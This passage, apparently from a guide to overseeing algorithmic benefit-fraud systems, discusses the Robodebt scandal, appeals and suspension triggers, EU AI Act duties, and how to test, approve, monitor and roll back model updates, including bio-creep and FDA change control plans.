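Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who later gave expert evidence to the inquiry, publicly warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". The tribunal that hears benefit appeals also ruled against averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

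Those rulings should have ended the scheme, but each one settled only the debt before the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department generally did not appeal, though an appeal could have led to a published ruling. The department could therefore lose a case, cancel that debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. Several inquiries by oversight bodies did not stop the scheme either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a law blog post (barnoldlaw, 2023), notes that the Royal Commission's report strongly criticised two of those bodies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the privacy regulator.

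Ministers also defended the scheme. Goulburn Post reports that the inquiry found Stuart Robert, one of the ministers responsible, had publicly cited statistics on the accuracy of debts "which he knew could not be right". Former prime minister Scott Morrison gave evidence that he had been told averaging was established practice, but the inquiry rejected this as untrue. Morrison disputes the findings. The preface to the inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls it "remarkable" how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal.

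In November 2019, a Federal Court case finally led the government to concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid and to stop raising debts that way. It later refunded or cancelled the affected debts. In 2021 the court approved a class-action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The inquiry also recommended that the authorities consider criminal or civil action against several people it did not publicly name.

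Robodebt is a warning for the benefit office, which plans to fix its model by averaging income over a longer period. This stops the model from misreading four-weekly wages, but it could create false earnings for anyone who changes or loses a job. The office can use the average as a reason to look at a claim, but an investigator still has to establish any overpayment from the actual pay dates.

### Whether appeals are an adequate safeguard

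There is a good case for relying on appeals. The claimant usually knows the facts best and has the strongest reason to present them. Someone who did not make the decision reviews it, and the office can focus its effort on disputed cases. The Australian tribunal also answered the central question correctly years before the government did.

The objection to appeals is that they leave the work of finding an error to the people it harmed. If all 3,800 wrongly flagged claimants appealed, and each spent five hours finding documents, writing a letter and chasing the reply, they would spend 19,000 hours in total. An officer who spent ten minutes checking pay dates before sending each of the 5,000 demands would need about 830 hours and could prevent many of the wrong ones. The office has little financial reason to make these checks if it keeps the money of everyone who doesn't appeal.

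The Michigan and Australian cases both support the objection, although two well-known disasters can't show how often appeals fail. In Michigan, poor notices kept people from using their rights. In Australia, people appealed and won, but the scheme continued anyway. Better access to appeals might have helped in Michigan, but it would have helped much less in Australia unless a ruling in one case also bound the department in similar cases.

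The objection is the stronger argument. People must be able to appeal decisions about them, but an office should not treat appeals as its method of quality control. Whoever demands payment should have to prove the debt first, and should not collect it until any appeal is over. If the office loses on a point that applies to other people, it should either appeal the ruling or apply it to all of them.

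### When to suspend a system

Both agencies kept using a faulty rule while evidence against it accumulated. An office can make that less likely by writing down in advance what will trigger a suspension and how much it will suspend:

- If a court, a tribunal or the office's own lawyers conclude that a rule is unlawful, the office stops applying it that day and pauses recovery of existing debts.
- If a fault affects a group the office can identify, it takes that group out of screening until the developers have repaired the fault.
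- If the office cannot tell whom a serious fault affects, it turns the whole model off.
- If a decision may have seriously harmed someone, the office pauses decisions of that type and keeps a copy of the model, the settings and the logs.

Suspending a model for only some cases often does little harm. If the office stopped screening people who are paid every four weeks, it would spare about 12 people a week a pointless investigation and miss about one overpayment a week. Turning off the whole model would mean missing about 22 overpayments a week, so it needs a more serious reason.

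The official who can order a suspension should not be responsible for the savings the system is supposed to deliver. Robodebt began as a budget measure, which gave the officials running it a reason to doubt reports of problems. Appeal reviewers are likely to notice a pattern of errors first, so they should be able to request a suspension and get a written answer within a working day. A second person should approve the restart, after seeing evidence that the office knows the cause and has found the people affected.

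Outsiders may also be able to stop a system. A provider can disable a faulty product, and courts and regulators can order an organisation to stop using it. In Australia, it took a court case to end averaging, more than four years after the scheme began.

### Corrective action, incidents and explanations under the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and tell the authorities.

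This duty concerns the system, and Article 20 does not mention past decisions. A provider could satisfy the article by repairing the income calculation and notifying the benefit office, even while 1,200 people were still waiting for refunds. Those people would have to seek a remedy under other law or from the office itself. The duty also arises only when a system breaches the Act, so it does not cover the errors of a system that meets every requirement but will still get some cases wrong.

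The European Commission's *Article 73* covers the reporting of serious incidents. The EU AI Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The reporting deadlines run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

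| Incident | Latest report |
| --- | --- |
| Widespread infringement of EU law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may submit an incomplete first report. On a strict reading, the reporting deadline can run from the day the deployer learns of an incident, so a slow deployer leaves the provider less time. If the benefit office learns of an incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 12 March, the provider has only four days left. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, so a hurried repair could break the rules. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, has seven days to take appropriate measures.

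A wrong repayment demand may not be a serious incident in itself, but it could become one if the claimant fell seriously ill after losing the money, or if the model's errors amounted to unlawful discrimination. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, 2025). None appears to have been published by early December 2026, so providers should treat the draft as provisional.

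Even the start date of Article 73 is disputed. The *Article 73* page on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website gives 2 August 2026, whereas Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, applies the postponed dates for high-risk systems, which means December 2027 for benefit screening. The amendments by the European Parliament and Council postponed Article 20 but not Articles 72 or 73. However, they also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and without those rules it is hard to say which systems Article 73 covers. The bank's reading therefore seems more workable.

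The dispute matters less for a benefit office already using its system, because the exemption for older systems probably covers incident reports too. The office may also have no authority to report to yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted in July that most member states were not on track to set up their market surveillance authorities by the August deadline.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III. It applies if the decision was based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and other laws can restrict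 it.

Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and gives no right to a changed decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A contributor to the website of AlgoSoc, a research programme, questions how much Article 86 adds if data protection law already contains a right to explanation, but concludes that it can still be useful. At the benefit office, a statement that "an AI system assisted in selecting your claim" would describe the system's role without helping anyone challenge the decision. An explanation that gave the two pay dates would let the care worker show that the demand was wrong.

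Article 86 also requires people to request an explanation, and a person who doesn't suspect an error is unlikely to do so. Appeals have the same gap. The office should therefore give the reasons for its decision in the first letter.

### Records and tests

One successful appeal from about a year ago is a good starting point. A reviewer should follow it from the original notice to the cause, the search for similar cases, the refunds and the proposed change. If the file ends with a letter to the appellant, the office has corrected a case but not its system. The office should also be able to produce:

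- the number of decisions, appeals and successful appeals for each group, beside the results of the latest sampled review;
- every search for similar cases, with its criteria, the number of people found and the number repaid;
- every tribunal or court defeat, with a note of whether the office appealed or applied the ruling to others;
- all requests to suspend the system, including refusals and the reasons for them;
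- for each possible serious incident, the dates on which the deployer and the provider became aware of it and reported it.

The reviewer can give a real notice, with the name removed, to someone outside the office and ask which fact they would dispute. If that person cannot tell, a low number of appeals is no evidence that the decisions are right. The reviewer should also choose ten people found in an earlier search for similar cases and check in the payment records whether they got their money back.

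## Choosing, testing and releasing a change

Refunds correct past decisions but don't fix the fault that caused them. To stop wrongly flagging people paid every four weeks, the benefit office could correct the income calculation, tell officers to check pay dates before opening an investigation, exclude these claims from screening, or retrain the whole model. The options differ in how quickly they work, how much testing they need and what else they might break.

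### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | What it changes | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the data feed | The inputs | A supplier sends wages in pence |
| Recalibrate | The probability attached to each score | Overpayments have become rarer, but riskier claims still score higher |
| Move the threshold | The number of flags | The scores are sound, but the office wants a different balance of errors |
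| Alter a rule | What staff do with certain claims | One recognisable pattern causes the errors |
| Retrain | How the model weighs the inputs | A new earnings limit has changed what the same details imply |
| Restrict the use | Which claims the system handles | The system fails for one group or benefit |
| Withdraw the system | Everything | The use is unlawful, or the fallback does better |

If the office retrained its model on wages recorded in pence, the new version would fit the faulty figures and fail once the supplier corrected them. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a guide to maintaining medical AI, likewise notes that the data processing may need fixing rather than the model.

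Recalibration converts old probabilities into new ones. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives the most common formula:

logit(new) = a + b × logit(old), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The intercept a raises or lowers every probability, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. If overpayments become half as common, an intercept of −0.70 with a slope of 1 turns a probability of 24% into about 14%. As long as b is positive, the claims stay in the same order, so recalibration cannot help someone paid every four weeks whom the model wrongly ranks above other claimants. *Learning from drops*, a paper on cancer prediction, therefore recommends recalibration where a model still ranks patients well, and more extensive revision where the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

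Changing a rule is often the fastest fix. An instruction to check pay dates, for example, can take effect the next day without changing the scores. But an office with thirty such exceptions will struggle to predict how they interact, so each one should have an expiry date.

Before withdrawing a system, the office should compare it with the fallback. A model whose precision had dropped to 15% would still find far more overpayments than random checks, which succeed 2% of the time. The office might have to withdraw it, however, if most of the errors fell on one group.

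### When the smallest change is best

A small change is easier to test and needs less data. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, replayed six years of updates to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter added data on about 456 patients and 60 deaths. Refitting all 15 parameters on the latest quarter gave an AUC of 0.570, worse than never updating (0.603), because 60 deaths were too few to estimate 15 parameters reliably. Adjusting only the intercept gave an AUC of 0.605 and much better probabilities. When each update used two years of new data, refitting did about as well as recalibration.

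When data is plentiful and conditions change, retraining can work better than recalibration. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) tested update policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Yearly recalibration left the average AUC at 0.608, the same as never updating, while yearly retraining raised it to 0.661.

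The office should therefore start with the smallest change that addresses the diagnosed cause, and move to a larger one if testing shows that the fault remains. Where the cause is uncertain, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining if

probability of a real shift > cost of a needless update / cost of keeping an outdated model

If an update costs £10,000 in testing and disruption, and an outdated model would cause £40,000 of avoidable errors, the office should retrain once it thinks a real shift is more than 25% likely. This assumes retraining would remove those errors, which is optimistic if the system's own decisions have distorted the new data.

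### Moving the threshold

Suppose the office wants to find more of the 800 overpayments it misses, so it lowers the threshold to flag 8,000 claims a year instead of 5,000. The figures below assume a retrained version that finds the same 1,200 overpayments in its first 5,000 flags but ranks the remaining claims better than the old one.

| | 5,000 flags | 8,000 flags | The extra 3,000 flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
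| Overpaid claims found | 1,200 | 1,440 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 3,800 | 6,560 | 2,760 |
| Precision | 24% | 18% | 8% |
| Recall | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Wrong flags per overpaid claim found | 3.2 | 4.6 | 11.5 |

Each further overpayment that the change finds brings 11.5 more wrong flags. The average rises only from 3.2 to 4.6 wrong flags per overpayment found, so a manager who sees only the averages will underestimate the number of extra wrong flags. The change is worthwhile only if finding one more overpayment is worth more than sparing 11.5 people an investigation.

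Testing the model can't settle that. Suppose each overpayment found brings in £500 and each investigation costs the office £30. The extra flags then bring in £120,000 and cost £90,000, so the office gains £30,000. If each wrongly flagged person also spends three hours finding documents, they lose 8,280 hours between them. At £10 an hour, that is £82,800, which is more than the office gains, so the change does more harm than good. Policymakers have to decide whether to count claimants' time, at what rate, and whether catching one overpayment justifies frightening a dozen people who did nothing wrong.

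The analysts should produce the table, with a breakdown by group, and the investigators should say whether they can handle 32 cases a day instead of 20. The decision belongs to an official who answers for both the money and the treatment of claimants, and has heard from claimants' representatives. For a change this large, that may mean a minister or an elected council. The head of the fraud team is a poor choice, because that team gets credit for finding overpayments but is not harmed by wrong flags. The provider should not decide either, but it does in effect when an office accepts the threshold supplied with the product.

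The change would also break the office's own limit of flagging at most 5% of correct claims, since it would flag 6,560 of the 98,000, or 6.7%. Within the limit, the office could add only about 1,200 flags, which would find roughly 96 more overpayments.

A new model can change the policy even if the threshold stays the same. If a retrained version gives everyone slightly higher scores, a threshold of 0.7 might produce 8,000 flags instead of 5,000. Rahman and Tabassum note that if a lender's scores shift sharply, risk committees and regulators may have to approve its cut-offs again. Before any release, the office should work out how many people the new version will flag at the existing threshold, and choose the threshold again if the number differs.

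### Testing a new version

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that whenever developers refine a model, they repeat every test done before its first release. A sensible order for the benefit office would be as follows.

| Step | Evidence needed to continue |
| --- | --- |
| Fresh data | A gain larger than chance would explain, on recent cases that nobody used to build or choose the new version |
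| Fixed regression cases | Past errors stay corrected, and someone has explained every new mistake |
| Subgroup results | Every group's error rate is within an agreed tolerance |
| Silent run | The new version copes with live inputs, and outcomes favour it where the versions disagree |
| Limited release | No unexpected rise in flags, overrides or complaints; a rehearsed rollback works |
| Comparison | Results on randomly assigned claims are consistent with the earlier tests |
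| Full release | A named person has approved it, and the alarms use the new baseline |

Developers usually try many versions of an update and keep the one with the best validation score, but that score is partly luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often this misleads them. Across five collections of datasets and simulated tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that improved the validation score brought no improvement on data held back from the start. The share was 38% to 64% for updates that raised the validation score by half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% for those that raised it by more than two points. A stricter rule cut the overall share to 1.7% or lower. Under this rule, developers choose an update using two-thirds of the data and test it on the remaining third, in rotation, and accept it only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum.

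The held-back data came from the same datasets as the rest, so updates may fall short of expectations more often when conditions change. The office should test on claims from after the training period. It should include randomly audited claims, because the old model selected all the other claims that have findings.

**Fixed regression cases** are stored cases with known answers that the office runs through every new version. The set should include examples of each past error, such as those involving four-weekly wages and blank fields, and of every kind of overpayment the system already catches. It should also include cases from earlier populations. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu and Wu (2024) studied models that detect collapsed lungs on scans. Retraining for new hospitals recovered up to 0.23 of AUC but significantly worsened results at the original hospital.

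An improved average can hide many new errors. Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 stored cases right and the new one gets 820. The new version may have corrected 20 cases and broken none, or corrected 100 and broken 80. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a "negative flip". *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct cases that are now wrong, which is 80/800 = 10% in the second scenario. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% in some language model updates, with more flips when the overall gain was small.

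Fixed test cases cannot replace fresh data, because developers know the cases and can tune a model to pass them. The known answers also go out of date. When the earnings rules change, somebody has to review every stored case that involves earnings.

**Subgroup results.** It is dangerous to release an update just because the test found no statistically significant harm to any group, though many offices would do so. This rule is easiest to pass when the office has very little data. Suppose a group has 200 correct claims in the test. The old version wrongly flags 8 of them. The new one clears 4 of those 8 but wrongly flags 10 others, so the error rate rises from 4% to 7%. Chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.09), so the office releases the update, even though the same data are compatible with an increase of about six percentage points.

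A new version passes a non-inferiority test only if the evidence shows that any harm is smaller than an agreed tolerance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that harmed one of 32 groups by slightly more than the tolerance. The "no detected harm" rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. If an update fails, their procedure keeps the old version.

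The drawback is that good updates fail too. In Zhang and colleagues' small experiments with real images of digits, every update failed, including one with better average accuracy, because each class had only 35 to 37 test examples. If the benefit office's two versions disagree on 5% of a group's correct claims, the office needs nearly 800 correct claims from that group for an equally good update to have an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of two points. For smaller groups, it will have to pool several years' claims or accept a wider tolerance and write down why. Delaying an update can also harm people, for example if the old version wrongly flags 12 four-weekly earners every week.

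In a **silent run**, the new version scores live claims while staff see only the old version's results. Suppose that in one month the old version flags 417 claims and the new one 400, with 340 in common. The shared flags can't show which version is better. The office needs outcomes for the 77 claims that only the old version flagged and the 60 that only the new one did, so it has to investigate those 60 as well, without telling investigators which version chose them. If it finds 5 overpayments among the 77 and 12 among the 60, the new version has led to more overpayments being found with fewer investigations. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would still do at least this well by chance about one time in fourteen, so running the test for another month or two would be sensible.

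**Limited release and comparison.** A silent run cannot show how officers will react to the new scores, so the office could next let the new version handle a random tenth of claims. That produces only about 42 flags a month. If the true precision is 24%, the precision measured in any one month could easily be anywhere from 11% to 37%. This step can therefore reveal crashes, confusing screens and a sharp rise in complaints, but not a moderate loss of accuracy. Even if each version handled half the claims for three months, the difference in precision would be uncertain by nearly five percentage points either way. Most of the evidence on accuracy has to come from the earlier steps, where both versions score the same claims.

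When a fault is too urgent to wait for these steps, the office can restrict the system's use or add a rule the same day, and test the permanent repair while that protection is in place.

### Rollback and the change record

Before release, the office should write down what would trigger a rollback, such as twice the expected number of flags in a day, and who can order it without calling a meeting. The table officers use to interpret the scores has to change back along with the model. Leaving the old version running in the background for a few months is worthwhile because staff can then see immediately whether an unusual week comes from the new version or from the claims.

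Rollback does not undo decisions, so the office still has to find and recheck the claims that the faulty version flagged. Rollback also brings back the fault that the update repaired, so four-weekly earners would need their temporary protection again.

*High Time for Pathology AI* asks for version control, responsible approval, an audit trail and a rollback plan for every update. Official guidance can be thinner. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found that the US military's main process for buying software gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model and how to trace its versions. A useful change record contains:

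- the fault, the evidence for its cause and the remedies that the office rejected;
- the exact versions of the model, training data, input code, threshold and rules, before and after;
- all test results, including failures, and the number of candidate versions that the developers tried;
- who approved the release, and who approved any change in the balance of errors;
- when the new version went live and for which claims;
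- the rollback version, its triggers and the person in charge;
- the improvement that the developers predicted, and what the office measured six months later.

The number of candidates matters because the best of fifty versions owes more to luck than the best of two.

### How often to update

A locked model stays the same until somebody approves a change. A big advantage is that the version in use is the one that passed the tests. The same claim gets the same score in March and in August, so a reviewer can reproduce a decision on appeal, and any change in performance must come from something other than the model. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's medical regulator requires locked algorithms for this consistency and does not allow devices to learn while in use. But a locked model becomes outdated if nobody updates it. According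 to Schnellinger and colleagues, the official US model for allocating donor lungs had only two updates between its adoption in 2005 and their study, although patients had become older and sicker.

Scheduled updates let the office wait for outcomes, run every test and train its staff. They also correct slow declines that never trigger an alarm, and a fixed date is hard for a busy manager to postpone. The main objection is that they waste work in years when little changes. Rahman and Tabassum compared yearly retraining with a policy that acted only when the data or the results had changed enough. Over nine years, the triggered policy needed one retraining and two recalibrations, and its AUC averaged 0.641, compared with 0.661 for yearly retraining. They estimated a saving of 73%, but this depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. They also chose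 and tested the triggers on the same nine years of data, and a real lender would not yet know which of last year's loans will default.

Continuous learning adjusts the model as new outcomes arrive, without a separate approval each time. The best argument for it is speed, since fewer people are exposed to an outdated model. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, cite a study in which continual learning generalised better than occasional retraining, and both did better than the original model left unchanged. During the pandemic, conditions changed too fast for yearly updates to keep up. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for hospital patients with COVID-19 that was due for an update whenever its calibration error over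 the latest 2,000 patients exceeded 0.03. Adjusting the intercept alone worked almost as well as full recalibration.

The risks are greater for more complex models. Neural networks can lose old abilities as they learn new cases (catastrophic forgetting). With continuous learning, nobody has tested the exact version of the model that decides today's claim. Continuous learning also needs quick and reliable outcomes, but the benefit office waits months for its findings. The office would do best with a locked model that it updates yearly and whenever an alarm has a confirmed cause. If it wants some automatic updating, it could let the intercept move within narrow limits and record every value.

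### Bio-creep

When each update is tested only against the version in use, small losses can add up over several updates. Suppose the office accepts any update that lowers recall by no more than one percentage point. Ten updates that each lose one point lower recall from 60% to 50%, and the office misses 200 more overpayments a year, although every update passed its test. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", which can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved.

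Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for a medical test that sorts patients into sick and healthy. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects, the same as recall) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than five points, and at least one of them rose. They compared six policies:

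- Blind approves everything.
- Reset tests each update against the last approved version.
- Baseline tests each update against the original version.
- BAC (bad approval count) requires an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals over a set period.
- BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) is similar, but allows more approvals after an update has proved clearly better than earlier versions.
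- Fixed never updates.

The table gives specificity in three of the simulations. The results for sensitivity were nearly the same.

| Policy | Updates slowly worsen (final) | Updates improve, then rise and fall (final) | Updates improve greatly (average over time) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | not reported | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Reset | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Baseline | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| BAC | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
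| BABR | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Fixed | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

In the first simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Under Reset, about nine updates passed, and both measures ended roughly seven points below where they started. Comparing updates only with the original model prevented this, but failed in the second simulation because, once the model had improved a great deal, an update much worse than the current model could still beat the weak original. BAC and BABR avoided both problems but were slower to approve real improvements in the third simulation.

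These simulations used invented updates, so they cannot show how common bio-creep is in practice. The guarantees also depend on a stable population. When the better version kept changing with the season, BAC ended at 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to design approval policies for changing populations.

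Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) propose a lifetime budget for such mistakes in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. Update r may use a share 6/(π²r²) of the budget, which is 61% for the first update, 15% for the second and 0.6% for the tenth. The tests become steadily stricter because the shares shrink. The shares never add up to more than 100%, however many updates follow.

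Sun and colleagues tested the budget on two AI systems that analyse data, one for drug studies and one for product trials, while a language model kept proposing updates. The systems were supposed to report a false positive at most 5% of the time. Without checks, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With the budget, they stayed at or below 4.5%. The method needs new test data for every update. Sun and colleagues could simulate that data, but a benefit office has to investigate real claims, so it can run far fewer tests.

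Zhang and colleagues mention simpler protections, such as comparing every release with a fixed reference or limiting the total loss over all releases. The office could combine them by running each candidate, the current version and the best earlier version on the same recent claims, and letting recall fall no more than, say, two points below that of the best earlier version. If a change in the law makes the earlier versions useless, somebody should formally approve a new reference, because an unapproved reset could hide years of decline.

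### Detecting a supplier's unannounced change

An office that uses a model on a supplier's servers may not learn that the supplier has updated the model until the results change. The office can find out sooner by sending the same invented claims through the system every night, by the same route as real claims, and comparing the answers with stored ones.

For an ordinary scoring model, the same input should give the same score, so any difference beyond rounding means something has changed. Using more cases lets the office detect smaller changes. If an update alters 1% of scores, 100 varied cases have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and 300 cases have a 95% chance. The test set should include many cases close to the threshold, where a small shift changes the decision, and the supplier should not know which cases it contains.

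A language model is harder to check because its wording, and sometimes its conclusion, can vary between runs of the same version. The office should compare conclusions, such as "refer" or "do not refer", instead of the text. It first runs the same 100 cases every night for a month and notes the usual answer to each. If about 4 answers a night differ from the usual one, an alarm set at 11 or more would go off by chance about once a year. After an alarm, the office reruns the cases and checks its own settings, reference documents and instructions to the model before blaming the supplier.

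Replacing the model in an AI system can greatly change its error rate. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment with a data-analysis agent in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the false positive rate from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%. That swap was deliberate, but an office would face the same risk if its supplier suddenly made a similar one.

When the office confirms that the supplier has changed the system, it is using a release it has not tested. The office should ask the supplier to restore the old version, or use its fallback, until the new one has passed the tests on fresh data, fixed cases and subgroups. The purchase contract can make this easier by requiring notice of every update and access to the previous version for several months.

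### Records and tests

A reviewer should ask to see the last update that the office rejected. An office that has approved every proposal for years either has unusually good developers or has tests that are too easy. The files should also contain:

- a change record for every release, including changes to thresholds and rules;
- the regression cases, with the origin and date of each, and at least one from a recent appeal;
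- results for the current version and the best earlier one on the same recent claims;
- for each threshold, the number of wrong flags per further overpayment found, and the name of the official who accepted it;
- the log of nightly checks on suppliers' models, with the follow-up to every alarm.

Two tests are worth running. In the first, the person on duty restores the previous version in a copy of the system and reruns a day's claims from when that version was in use. The scores should match the logged ones. In the second, the reviewer secretly connects the nightly check to a different version of the supplier's model and waits to see whether anyone reports the change.

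## When a change needs new approval

The law may require a fresh assessment before the benefit office releases a repair, even if the office has tested it and a named person has signed it off. If a regulator took three months to approve the new income calculation, the old version would wrongly flag about 150 more people who are paid every four weeks in the meantime. But if nobody outside the office ever reviewed its changes, a few years of retraining, new thresholds and added inputs could produce a system substantially different from the one that was approved.

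Regulators can require approval of each important change. An independent expert then sees the test results and can stop a bad update before it affects anyone. But useful repairs have to wait in the same queue as risky changes. Developers may also save up several changes for one large submission, making it harder to tell which one caused a new fault.

A regulator can remove the wait for approval by approving a range of changes in advance, together with the tests each must pass. However, the developer has to anticipate each change, and the regulator has to judge it before anyone has built it. A plan written at launch could have covered yearly retraining at the benefit office, but probably not a fix for the pay-cycle fault, which nobody had foreseen.

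The fastest option is to let organisations make changes, notify the people concerned and face inspection later. Organisations can then respond quickly to surprises, but a harmful change keeps hurting people until an inspector finds it. This option suits changes that are easy to reverse, and it works only if the organisation has kept the old version and the test results.

### Approval in advance for medical devices

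The FDA reviews a medical device as it is at one point in time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that this approach fits poorly with AI software, which developers expect to keep changing. A manufacturer generally has to make a new submission for any change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress authorised it in 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

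The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and asks for three documents. The FDA's December 2024 issue of the same guidance describes them in detail:

- **Description of modifications:** a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data of the same type. It states how often each change will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether it will reach every device or only those at certain sites.
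- **Modification protocol:** the procedure for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks.

The tests must compare a new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps prevent the gradual decline known as bio-creep. If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, say, a faulty disk corrupted the test images, but a manufacturer could also use it as an excuse to repeat a test until the new version passes. An inspector should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

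The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face seizure of the device or a court order. A plan also can't include changes that take the device beyond its intended use.

### A permitted and a non-permitted change

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. A new version must have significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity must stay within an agreed margin of the original device's. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the August 2025 guidance kept this example.

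The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the margin is two percentage points, and the manufacturer tests both versions on the same 1,000 episodes. The original detects 900. The retrained version misses 20 of those but detects 15 that the original missed, for a total of 895. Its sensitivity is half a point lower, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so any loss is probably smaller than the margin. If false alarms also fell significantly, the manufacturer can update the labelling, tell users and release the new version without a new submission.

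In the non-permitted case, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to add this claim, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. The distinction makes sense because a warning about a patient who still looks well may lead to different treatment from an alarm about one who is already unstable. On a strict reading, the plan would not allow the manufacturer to release this version even without the new claim, because false alarms have not fallen.

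A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer alters the test. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for a group of patients, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission. The benefit office would have the same problem if it redefined "overpaid" between writing its test plan and running the test.

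### How many devices have a plan

Most manufacturers do not use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 17%. Of the 28 plans, 15 were in radiology, 4 in neurology and 3 in anaesthesiology. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined. The studies used different samples, and at least one may have missed some plans, but on either count at least five in six devices had none.

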